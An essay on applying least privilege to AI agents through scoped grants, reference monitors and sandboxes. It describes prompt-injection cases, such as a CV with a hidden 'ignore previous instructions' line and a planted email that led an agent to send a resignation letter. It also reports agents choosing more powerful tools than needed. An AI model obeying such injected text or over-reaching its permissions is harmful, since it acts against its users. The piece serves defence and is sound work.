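# Least privilege for AI agents: how limiting permissions contains damage, and whether standards should require it

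## Permissions, AI agents and the principle of least privilege

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program or user should have only the permissions the job requires. A permission is a right to perform a given operation on a given object, such as reading one folder or sending mail from one address. For most of the principle's history, engineers applied it to programs whose steps a programmer had written in advance. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It might search a company's files, edit code or book a flight. What it can do depends on the access it has been given, and anyone who misleads the agent can use that same access.

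### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it descriptions of tools, each with a name and the form of input it takes. The model can then produce a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries out the request. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers building on its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". The software returns the result to the model, which then produces its next output.

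In an example from Anthropic, a user asks about the weather where they are. The model first outputs a call to a tool named get_location. The developer's program runs the tool, which returns "San Francisco, CA". The model then outputs a call to get_weather with that city as an input, and the result is 59°F and mostly cloudy. The model writes an answer in plain words only after it has both results.

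Bigger agents do the same thing for longer. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes this process in the company's coding agent. The program around the model runs each tool call, adds the output to the prompt (the text the model works from), and queries the model again until it produces a message for the user instead of another call. The model can make hundreds of calls before that message.

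A model's tool call has no effect until another program runs it, and that program can refuse. The results are a weak point, because whatever a tool returns, including a web page or a stranger's email, joins the text the model uses to choose its next step.

An agent's access comes from four sources. The tool list names the operations the model can request. Credentials are the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions that other services accept as proof of who is asking. The account is the operating-system user under which the tools' code runs, which determines the files and programs that code can touch. The network determines which other machines the code can connect to. Together, these sources determine the agent's grant, which is all the permissions it holds at a given moment. A developer can narrow the grant further by limiting the inputs a tool accepts, the data the grant covers, how long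 it lasts and what the agent may pass on to other agents.

The tool list is the easiest of the four to inspect, but it can be badly misleading. Suppose an agent has one tool for reading mail and another, bash, for running typed commands. Anthropic classes bash as a tool that runs in the developer's own application, so its commands have the same access as that application's account. If the account can read a file containing the mail password, the password also permits sending, and the network allows a connection to the mail server, then the agent can send mail even though its list has no tool for doing so. Removing the file, the sending right or the connection would stop the agent from sending mail this way.

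### The principle and its companions

Saltzer and Schroeder gave least privilege its classic wording in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They were writing about computers shared by many people, and one of their examples is an airline. A reservations clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might want to keep that list from the reservations clerk, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management.

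Because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. The sixth, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. The main reason applies even without an attacker, which matters for agents because an agent can delete the wrong folder through a simple misreading. Here, "compromise" therefore means any state in which the agent's choices no longer serve its user, whether through attack or error.

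A second principle, fail-safe defaults, is that a system should deny access unless a listed condition permits it. The reason is that users soon complain when a designer forgets to permit something legitimate, whereas a failure to forbid something harmful may go unnoticed because everything appears to work. An agent that may run any command except those on a blocked list is prone to the second mistake, since somebody has to think of every harmful command beforehand.

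Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permissions may have changed since. For an agent, the principle implies a check at every tool call. It also requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. This is difficult with agents, because the software that receives a tool call can identify the agent that sent it but can't easily determine whose words led the model to produce it.

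The paper presents its eight principles as less binding than later citations might suggest. They "do not represent absolute rules" and "serve best as warnings". A violation is a reason to review the design, and the review may find that the trouble is unimportant. Another of the eight principles is that protection should be easy enough for people to apply routinely and correctly. The paper therefore supports a strong presumption in favour of least privilege, but a strict obligation would need further arguments.

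### Permission, authority and capability

There is also some doubt about what should be "least". Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish a program's permissions, which cover what it may do to objects it can access directly, from its authority, which covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs. In their example, Alice may read a file that Bob may not, but she may talk to Bob and sends him copies of the text. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission.

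An AI agent might have no permission to access a payroll database but be free to message a second agent that reads the database and answers questions. An audit of the first agent's permissions would find nothing wrong. Miller and Shapiro think it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority, and they call the difference enormous.

The design of a program affects the access it needs, as two commands for copying a file show in Unix, a family of operating systems. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the cp program two file names. Cp must open the files itself, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. In "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell (the program that reads typed commands) opens the two files and passes them to the cat program, which needs no other access. Cat still runs with all the user's authority, as programs on ordinary operating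 systems usually do. Miller and Shapiro point out that even Solitaire, which only needs to draw in a window and perhaps save a game, can read its user's email. An agent that a developer starts from their own account, with no further limits, likewise has all the developer's authority.

Authority is harder to calculate than permission because it depends on how the programs involved behave. If an analyst looks only at how permissions are arranged, the answer to whether Bob could ever read the file is either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". Knowing how the programs behave can make a "maybe" more definite. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms and of these bounds on authority. When one of the programs is a language model, nobody can predict its behaviour with much confidence, so a "no" that follows from permissions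 alone is especially valuable.

In machine learning, "capability" means a skill, such as writing working code, but in security it means a right to act. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines it as an unforgeable ticket that proves the holder may access the object named on it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, prefer to describe it as a reference that both identifies an object and carries the right to use it, and they consider the open files passed to cat to be nearly capabilities. A model's skill does not determine its rights, so even a weak model can hold the administrator's password. Capability scoping, which means narrowing the permissions granted to an agent, uses the security sense.

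### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Miller and colleagues call authority "ambient" when a program uses it without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to pass. When a Unix program asks to open a file, it presents no credential specific to that request. Whether the request succeeds usually depends on the account the program runs under.

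The standard story of how this goes wrong comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy calls it "nearly true". It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they had the compiler record them in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and gave it permission to write files in that directory.

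The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user who had come across that name gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system found the licence and allowed it, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging text.

Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users had legitimate access there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code. It could refuse BILL by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for every new sensitive file. Meanwhile, the general rules for opening a file grew to contain fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

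Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, with no way to keep them apart. Tymshare tried a new system call that let a program "switch hats" to state which authority it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two hats. Hardy came to favour giving the compiler a capability for STAT alone and having each user pass in a capability for their own output file. A user with no right to write to BILL could not pass in a capability for it.

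Miller and colleagues define a deputy as a program that manages authority from several sources, and a confused deputy as one that somebody has manipulated into using its authority wrongly. Least privilege would have solved part of Tymshare's problem. The compiler needed to write only to STAT but had a licence for the whole directory, so a narrower licence would have protected BILL. STAT would still have been at risk, because a user could have named it as the debugging file just as easily. Hardy makes this point in brackets, as a warning to anyone who hopes to manage without capabilities.

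### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. David C gives a mild example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter uses a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model does so.

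David C is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber security authority. The title of his piece refers to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into something like a web form and the database runs them. Engineers can prevent this by sending the user's input separately from the command, so the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. David C argues that a language model offers no such separation. Its prompt is one sequence of tokens, or pieces of text, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. Developers can filter suspicious phrases, mark outside text as data, or train the model to give priority to its real instructions. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't separate instructions from data the way the database fix does.

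This puts an agent in the position of Hardy's compiler. It acts with its user's permissions, but some of the text that steers it comes from strangers, and nothing in the prompt reliably separates that text from the user's instructions. A programmer could fix the compiler by rewriting it to use each authority only for its intended purpose, but David C calls the language model "inherently confusable". Once it can call tools, he says, developers should assume the worst that an attacker with direct access to those tools could do. This worst case is roughly what security engineers call the blast radius.

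OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that can do much of what the user can do in their web browser. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent. In one successful attack, the second model planted an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send the chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter on the user's behalf. OpenAI used the attack to train a more resistant version, but still concluded that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

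Neither source proves that a complete defence is impossible. David C, the government specialist, reasons from how current models work and says only that the attack "may never be totally mitigated". OpenAI is making a forecast, but its admission deserves some weight because it sells the product and would gain a good deal by announcing a complete defence. As of December 2025, neither could identify a defence that rules out prompt injection.

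Both recommend limiting what the agent can reach. OpenAI advises people to run the agent logged out of their accounts whenever the task doesn't need a login, which is least privilege applied to credentials. David C repeats a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An unknown correspondent isn't allowed to send mail from the user's account, so under this rule an agent reading that correspondent's email couldn't send any either, and the resignation letter would not have been sent. But the agent also couldn't answer the email, which is a large part of what people want a mail agent to do.

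## What has to be limited: tools, arguments, data, time and delegation

A list of tools isn't enough to describe most useful grants, which give an agent more than the right to read but less than full access to the user's account. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use the term "authorization envelope" for a record that sets out which operations an agent may perform for a task, on which objects, for which recipients, during what period, and how far it may pass its authority on. A scoped grant implements this as a list of operations, each with conditions that ordinary software can check when the agent makes a call. The software refuses any call that isn't on the list or fails a condition.

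### An invoice agent and two possible grants

In a hypothetical example, an accounts clerk receives supplier invoices by email. Her agent reads them, matches each one to a purchase order (the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price) and drafts a payment. The clerk checks the drafts and releases the ones that look right.

The quickest way to set this up is to run the agent under the clerk's own login, which permits 14 operations and keeps working until somebody changes the password. A narrower grant permits four operations and expires after 30 minutes.

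| Operation | Broad grant (the clerk's full login) | Narrow grant (30 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Every folder | The supplier invoices folder |
| Send mail | Yes | No |
| Delete mail | Yes | No |
| Set up mail forwarding | Yes | No |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes |
| Create or change purchase orders | Yes | No |
| Read supplier records | Yes | Yes |
| Add suppliers | Yes | No |
| Change suppliers' bank details | Yes | No |
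| Draft payments | Any amount, any account | Under $5,000, to accounts already on file |
| Release payments | Yes | No |
| Cancel payments | Yes | No |
| Read the company's bank statements | Yes | No |
| Export financial reports | Yes | No |

With the narrow grant, the agent can still do most of the morning's work. It can't draft a payment for a $7,200 invoice, or for a supplier whose account isn't on file, so the clerk handles those herself.

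### Seven limits on a grant

Surapani and colleagues argue that least privilege for agents has to apply at five levels: tool inventory, invocation, argument, data and delegation. It is as important to limit how long permissions last, which they discuss separately, and which machines the agent's tools can connect to.

The tool inventory is the set of tools the agent can see. A broad inventory would give the invoice agent every function in the finance system, while a narrow one would give it four tools. Agents often get more tools than they need because it is convenient for developers. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a page from a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, describes a developer who wants an agent to read documents and picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. OWASP also warns against open-ended tools. An agent that saves a file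 by running a shell command can run any other shell command too, while a tool that only writes files doesn't give it that ability. Inventories can also grow after launch. If someone approves an agent to read a calendar and later connects it to email or payments, the agent gains new powers without any change to its code, so Surapani and colleagues want each added tool to require new approval.

Limits on invocation make a tool available only when the current step calls for it. With a broad setting, the invoice agent can draft a payment at any time, even while it is still reading mail. A narrower setting makes the drafting tool available only after an invoice has matched a purchase order. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a two-step plan in which an agent works out a total with a calculator and then emails the result. The agent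 has no email tool during the first step, so an instruction injected then can't make it send anything.

Limits on arguments restrict the details of a call, such as the file, the recipient or the amount. For example, a limit might allow only payments under $5,000 to an account on file, instead of any payment. Common permission systems are often too coarse for this. OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise one application to act in another, describes permissions as scopes. A scope such as email.send permits sending mail but doesn't restrict the recipient or the content. Surapani and colleagues note that a newer extension to OAuth can carry the details of a particular transaction, though somebody still has to derive those details from the user's request. Limits on single calls also don't restrict totals. Forty drafts of $4,900 each would pass the invoice agent's check and add up to $196,000,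 so a careful company might cap the number of drafts as well.

Data limits control how much of a tool's output reaches the model. A supplier record might contain a contact's phone number, a tax number, bank details and the contract. A broad setting returns the whole record, while a narrow one returns only the supplier's name and reference number, and the payment tool looks up the bank account itself. The agent can then draft a payment without the account number appearing in its prompt.

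An agent can delegate part of its work to another agent. Suppose the invoice agent starts a second agent to read a long attachment. It could pass on the clerk's whole login, or only access to that one file. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The sub-agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the call. Even when every agent has narrow permissions, those permissions can combine in ways no one intended.

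The invoice agent could have a login that works indefinitely or a grant that ends after 30 minutes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes leases that get shorter as permissions get more powerful. In its illustrative settings, an agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20. However, a time limit only roughly matches how long a task takes. If the invoice agent finishes in ten minutes, it keeps permissions it no longer needs for another twenty, and if it is slow, the grant runs out before the task is done. Expiry also can't take back what the agent has already read, so the proposed system keeps a record that the session has touched sensitive data, even after the read permission has gone, until it discards the agent's context.

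A broad network setting lets an agent's tools connect to any address on the internet, but the invoice agent needs to reach only the mail server and the finance system. Restricting network access matters most for agents that can run code, since code can send a file to a stranger's server without using the mail tool. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on cloud platforms to provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

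### Permissions granted and permissions needed

Let G be the set of permissions the agent holds, and N(t) the set that task t needs. Over-privilege is G minus N(t), the permissions the agent holds but the task doesn't need. For the task of drafting payments for this morning's routine invoices, N(t) is roughly the narrow grant, so an agent with the clerk's full login has ten whole operations it doesn't need.

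Counting operations understates the excess, because each permission covers an operation on a particular object. If the clerk's mailbox has 20 folders, her login carries 20 permissions to read a folder, and the agent needs only one. Parkinson and colleagues give a real example from GitHub, a service that stores code in projects called repositories. One older type of access token gives an agent about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them all on every repository the user can access. To summarise one repository's open issues, the agent needs only two of those tools, both read-only, and only in that repository. For a user with 50 repositories, the token allows about 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two.

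The opposite difference, N(t) minus G, is the set of permissions the agent needs but lacks. An agent with no permissions has no over-privilege but is useless, so a small G can't be the only aim. Under the narrow invoice grant, the agent lacks a permission it needs whenever a $7,200 invoice arrives. The company chose this deliberately because it would rather have the clerk handle large payments than let the agent draft them.

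It is hard to define which tools an agent needs, because the answer depends on which others it has. *PRISM* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures a tool's necessity as how much adding it to a given set of tools raises the agent's chance of completing the task. Suppose the invoice agent can find an agreed price either by reading a purchase order or by querying the company's entire database. Removing either tool makes no difference while the other is available, so each looks unnecessary, but the agent needs one of them. A task can therefore have several minimal sets of tools, and least privilege requires choosing the least powerful.

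The agent may not make that choice well by itself. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) reports simulated tests on tasks that any of several tools could complete. According to a summary by Parkinson and colleagues, 6 of the 11 agents used a more powerful tool than necessary in more than 30% of cases. Every task offered interchangeable tools, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents overreach in ordinary use. But it suggests that somebody should remove the database tool rather than rely on the agent to ignore it.

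Even when a permission is useful for the task, the user's request must authorise it. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on packages of instructions and code for agents, counts an action as over-privileged if it is unnecessary for the task or goes beyond the authority given by the user's request. Adding a new bank account to a supplier's record might be the only way to draft a certain payment. But a clerk who asks for drafts hasn't authorised anyone to change bank details, so that permission doesn't belong in N(t), and the agent should leave the invoice for her.

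### Why nobody knows N(t) exactly

A traditional app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and an analyst can check that list against the code. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) that an agent has no such fixed program, only a request in ordinary language that can change from one moment to the next.

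In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, another service for managing code, to say that the work is done. The agent needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it shouldn't have access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. This request is clear, but the user might then ask for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. While preparing it, the agent might find that issue 745 depends on another issue and decide to read that one too.

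The user would probably welcome this, but it means N(t) can depend on text the agent finds along the way, which an attacker could have written. A note that issue 745 depends on another issue reaches the model through the same channel as a planted instruction to open a confidential issue. Christodorescu and colleagues suggest judging such a change by where the text came from and how far the change widens the task, but they also say current agents can't reliably establish where text came from.

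The invoice agent has the same problem. If the clerk types "deal with this morning's invoices", she might want it only to draft payments, or also to write to a supplier who has charged the wrong price, or even to make the payments. Someone has to guess which permissions the agent needs before it starts. If they allow too few, the work stalls, and if they allow too many, the agent holds permissions the clerk never intended. Researchers have built systems that make this estimate automatically, but no system can work out a detail that the clerk hadn't decided.

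### One grant for every task

The company can avoid most of this guessing by giving the agent one permanent grant. But for the agent to finish every task, that grant has to include every permission that at least one task needs, which is the union of all the sets N(t).

Suppose the clerk has three jobs for the agent. Drafting payments takes the four operations in the narrow grant. Chasing suppliers for overdue invoices takes three, which are reading purchase orders, reading supplier records and sending mail. The month-end summary takes two, reading bank statements and exporting reports. A fixed grant that covers all three jobs has seven different operations, so the agent has three more than it needs to draft payments, four more than it needs to chase suppliers and five more than it needs for the summary, even though the company had a good reason for each permission.

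The combination of permissions is more worrying than the numbers. None of the three jobs involves both reading mail from outside and sending mail. An agent with the permissions for all three can do both, and can also read the company's bank statements. An instruction in a fake invoice could then make it email the statements to a stranger. Parkinson and colleagues make the same point with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. The danger comes from holding these permissions together, so someone who reviews each call by itself won't see it.

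The Singapore Consensus advises developers to base permissions on the current task rather than the agent's lasting identity, and to adjust them as the task evolves. I think this is the right ideal, but it has drawbacks. Luo and colleagues think a separate set of permissions for every task would be too fine-grained to reuse or review easily, so they group tasks into roles, each with its own tools. If there are too few roles, dissimilar tasks share one, and either some tasks fail or the role accumulates extra permissions.

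Changing a grant mid-session also creates a problem. After the drafts are done, the clerk might ask the agent to email the suppliers whose invoices didn't match. The agent then needs permission to send mail while its prompt still contains everything those suppliers wrote. Christodorescu and colleagues note that wiping the agent's context first would be secure but could lose useful work, in this case the list of mismatches. They consider it an open research question how to widen a grant safely while untrusted text is still in the context.

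### How least privilege differs from neighbouring ideas

OWASP has also introduced a principle of "least agency" in its list of risks for AI agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes as giving agents only "the minimum autonomy required to perform safe, bounded tasks". Autonomy and permission can vary independently. With the narrow grant, the invoice agent could wait for the clerk's request and stop after each draft, or it could run every night and choose which invoices to process. The second arrangement would give it much more autonomy, though its permissions while it ran would be the same. An agent that had the clerk's full login but asked her before each step would have little autonomy and a lot of privilege.

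OWASP's earlier page on excessive agency divides the problem into excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and illustrates them with an assistant that summarises email. The developer can choose a tool that only reads mail, log in to the mail service with read-only access, or make the user press "send" on every message. The first two remedies are forms of least privilege, while the third reduces autonomy. Least agency does not replace least privilege, because an agent that waits for instructions can still do great damage if its login permits too much. Auth0, a company that sells login software, suggests otherwise by putting its discussion of OWASP's list under the heading "Moving From Least Privilege to Least Agency".

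A more serious argument for treating autonomy separately comes from *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), which observes that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the power to approve someone else's access, and that ordinary permission reviews can miss this. For example, an invoice agent might be unable to open the bank statements but able to approve a colleague's request to see them. This is a good objection to counting only what an agent can open directly, but it is weaker against least authority in Miller and Shapiro's sense, which already includes effects that an agent brings about through others.

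Data minimisation limits the information that a system collects or passes on. It overlaps with least privilege at the data level, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) explicitly connects the two through a "data minimizer" that gives each temporary agent only the information its task requires. Hiding suppliers' phone numbers from the invoice agent would be data minimisation. But limiting an agent's data doesn't determine which actions it may take. An agent that sees only a supplier's reference number can still release a payment to that supplier if it has permission.

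Human approval is a check on an action the agent can perform. If the invoice agent can release payments but must ask the clerk first, one hurried click completes a bad payment. Under the narrow grant, only the clerk can release money, so the agent has no such request to make. Her review of the drafts is still a form of human approval, and a careless review could let a false invoice through. People may not review such requests carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but anyone who says yes that often is likely to stop reading closely.

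Sandboxing enforces some of the limits above by running an agent's code in an isolated environment that restricts its access to files, programs and the network. Surapani and colleagues note that a sandbox may stop a command that would delete every file on a machine but can't determine whether the user's task authorises a particular email. A sandbox around the invoice agent could likewise protect the clerk's computer. But if the agent had her full login and a connection to the finance system, it could still release a $90,000 payment, because the request would look like any other from the clerk.

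## Limits enforced outside the model and limits stated in a prompt

The company could try to stop its invoice agent from releasing payments by writing "never release a payment" in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions that the model reads first. This is a behavioural control, because it works only if the model follows the instruction. The company could instead leave the release operation out of the agent's permissions, so that the finance system refuses any request to release a payment, whatever the model's reason for making it. This is a structural control, because software outside the model enforces the limit.

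One way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to imagine that an attacker writes every tool call the agent makes. A limit stated in the prompt no longer protects anything, but a finance system that enforces its own limit still blocks the payment. Some guard software fails this test even though it runs separately from the agent. *NOMOS* (2026) describes systems in which a second language model reads the conversation and approves or blocks each call. The second model may be harder to mislead, but the limit still depends on a model's decision. Some designs combine the two approaches. VeriGuard, for example, enforces its rules in verified code but relies on a language model to supply the facts that the code checks.

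Guidance published in September 2026 rejects prompts as a security control. Its lead authors are Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes them as writing that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" and that the model is "never the control". They consider denying tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for agent security. AWS has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells security services for agents and created Cedar, one of the two policy tools the guidance names. But researchers have reached a similar view. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a fixed policy outside the model as the dominant pattern among defences.

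### One tool call through a default-deny check

Suppose the invoice agent has matched a $4,800 invoice to a purchase order. The model outputs a call to a tool named draft_payment, with the supplier's reference number and the amount. The program around the model first passes the call to a reference monitor, a component that checks every request before it can take effect.

The monitor first checks that the tool exists and accepts these inputs. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), the monitor rejects unknown tools and any argument that a tool's registration doesn't allow. Next, the monitor collects the facts it needs, such as whether this supplier has a bank account on file. It should get them from the finance system, because an injected instruction could have led the model to write "account verified" in the call.

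Then the monitor decides. *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives an exact rule for this. If p stands for the permits that apply to a call, r for the requirements and f for the prohibitions, then:

allow ⇔ (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and (not f₁ and not f₂ and …) and no error

Here, the permit lets the invoice agent draft payments. The requirements are that the amount is under $5,000 and the account is on file. The company might also prohibit payments to any supplier whose bank details changed in the past week. If the call passes, the monitor releases it to the finance system, which creates the draft and returns a confirmation for the model to read. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can attach the credential when it releases the call, so the model never sees it.

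If a fake invoice leads the model to call release_payment, the monitor refuses the call because no permit covers it, even though no rule forbids it. The monitor also refuses a draft if the finance system is down and can't confirm the account, because that counts as an error. *Sapien* (2026), a research system that generates a policy for each task, sends refusals back to the agent so that it can correct itself without interrupting the user.

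This protection depends on how the company sets up the monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) lists three classical properties of a reference monitor: every call must pass through it, the agent must not be able to alter it, and people must be able to analyse and test it. *Agenra* (2026) applies the second property by letting the agent request actions but not change the policy or issue approvals.

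Even a perfect monitor enforces only the rules it has. If the company forgets to limit the amount, the monitor will allow a draft for any amount. *Agenra* gives the example of a compromised directory that returns the wrong address while the monitor correctly follows its lookup rule. Similarly, if a fraudster has already changed a supplier's account in the finance system, the invoice agent's payment will pass every check.

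### Prompts and enforced checks in the same test

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared both kinds of control on two small open models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models worked on 13 tasks with 12 tools, and some of the material they read contained planted instructions. Each combination of model and defence had 156 attack runs. The table gives the share of runs that achieved the attacker's goal.

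| Defence | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Marked outside text and a model as detector | 10% | 0% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Strict checks on arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 1% | 8% |

With permissions tied to the task, the two models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, about as often as with no defence, but the calls rarely had any effect. The limits also didn't make the agents less useful. The larger model completed 99% of ordinary tasks with or without them, while the smaller one improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked some of the model's own mistaken calls.

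The detector is a behavioural control, and on the larger model it did better than any enforced check used alone. But the attacks were fixed texts, and nobody adapted them to get past the detector. Aljumaily and colleagues cite other work in which adaptive attackers beat 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. They also say that their results don't apply to frontier models. So the test shows how enforcement can contain a misled model, but not how often the best current models are misled.

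### Four places to enforce a limit

The simplest limit is to leave a tool off the list the model sees. Microsoft recommends giving agents a preset list of approved tools. The software must also reject calls to anything else, since a model can output the name of a tool that isn't on the list. But a tool list can't control how the agent uses the tools it has. An attacker who wants a report sent to the wrong person can use the same mail tool the task needs, which helps explain why the list of permitted tools did so poorly in the table.

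A policy check on each call can also inspect the recipient. AWS re:Post's *Secure your AI agents on AWS* describes a gateway in front of the tools with separate Cedar rules for each tool, where a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that allows it. In a separate test by Aljumaily and colleagues, simple argument checks would have admitted 18 of 33 working attack variants, while stricter checks would have admitted 6. Some variants hid an extra address in a list of recipients or used a file path that led out of the permitted folder.

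Shell commands are particularly hard to check. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from a list of servers. The monitor can track the data when writing and copying files are separate tools, but with one general shell tool it receives only strings of text and can enforce the rule only approximately. A command can also start a script that does many things without making another tool call, and the monitor can't observe them.

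The credential can still limit such a script. Under OAuth, the user approves a set of scopes and an authorisation server issues an access token, which the agent's software presents with each request. The service checks the token, so a script whose token only permits reading mail can't send any, even if it contacts the mail server directly. Microsoft advises services to check permissions again on every call instead of trusting the program that sent it.

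The last place to enforce limits is the operating system or network, where a sandbox can restrict code whether or not it makes tool calls. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends confining a coding agent to one project in a disposable environment. He would block network access except to the hosts the project needs and an internal store of software packages. Companies often leave a gap by approving public package sites so that installations will work.

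Network rules also can't reliably stop an agent from sending data to an approved host. A request for a web page can carry data in its address, and a firewall that allows the host will usually let the request through. Thakker doesn't think this can be solved at the network level, so he would require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or does anything else of consequence.

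Each place where a limit can be enforced has gaps, so a company gains from using several. For example, Thakker would put the rule against changing a project's main branch in the version control system, so that it holds even if the agent gets around its command policy. Under the AWS and SANS guidance, companies should respond to an incident in several places at once by revoking credentials, blocking outgoing traffic, disabling tools and restricting data.

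### Narrow credentials and credential brokers

Giving an agent a narrow credential starts with deciding whose permissions it uses. Thakker advises against lending it a person's login, because the agent could then reach everything that person can, and no one could tell from the logs which of them had acted. He would give the agent its own identity and attach a person's identity when it works for them. The agent can then do only what both are allowed to do. If the clerk may release payments but the invoice agent may not, the agent can't release one on her behalf.

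An agent's standing permissions may still be too broad for a particular step. On AWS's platform for running agents, the agent's role applies to everything it does, and developers can't use the platform's settings to narrow it for a single call. The agent's code can instead request temporary credentials with a stricter policy, and AWS notes that the code can get different credentials for different tool connections. Similarly, OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another, which can be valid for a single service and carry fewer scopes.

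The same approach can limit what the agent reads. The AWS and SANS guidance recommends running each query with the user's permissions and filtering the results before they reach the model. If a user can't open a salary record in the normal application, the agent can't retrieve it for them either.

A thief can use a short-lived token only until it expires. But if the agent also holds a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens, it still has what Thakker calls a long-lived secret "by another name". He suggests tying a token to the machine that requested it, so that a stolen copy doesn't work elsewhere.

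A credential broker is a separate program that holds passwords and tokens so that the agent never receives them. The agent sends its request to the broker, which attaches the password or token and forwards the request. An injected instruction to print the password then fails because the agent doesn't have it. This is especially useful for services that accept only permanent keys.

A broker doesn't stop the agent from misusing the access that the secret provides. If it attaches the clerk's full credential to any request, the agent can send a request to release a payment and the finance system will accept it. Thakker calls such a proxy "a confused deputy waiting for instructions", and it resembles Hardy's compiler. The broker must check which agent is making the request, which destinations that agent may contact and what it may do there. Thakker describes other mistakes, such as using one credential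 for every agent, which makes them look identical in the logs, or keeping the secrets on the same machine as the agent.

### Where Model Context Protocol servers fit

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A client in the agent's program connects to an MCP server, which publishes a list of tools and runs the calls it receives. A company can apply all four kinds of limit to this setup by hiding some of the server's tools from the model, putting a proxy that checks calls between the client and server, issuing narrow credentials for each connection, and running the server in a sandbox.

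The monitor in *Causality Laundering* is a proxy of this kind, and its guarantee depends on the agent having no other route to the tools. An agent with a shell might have another route. An MCP server can also become a confused deputy if it uses the same powerful credential for every caller to access the service behind it.

### Whether agents choose the narrower tool

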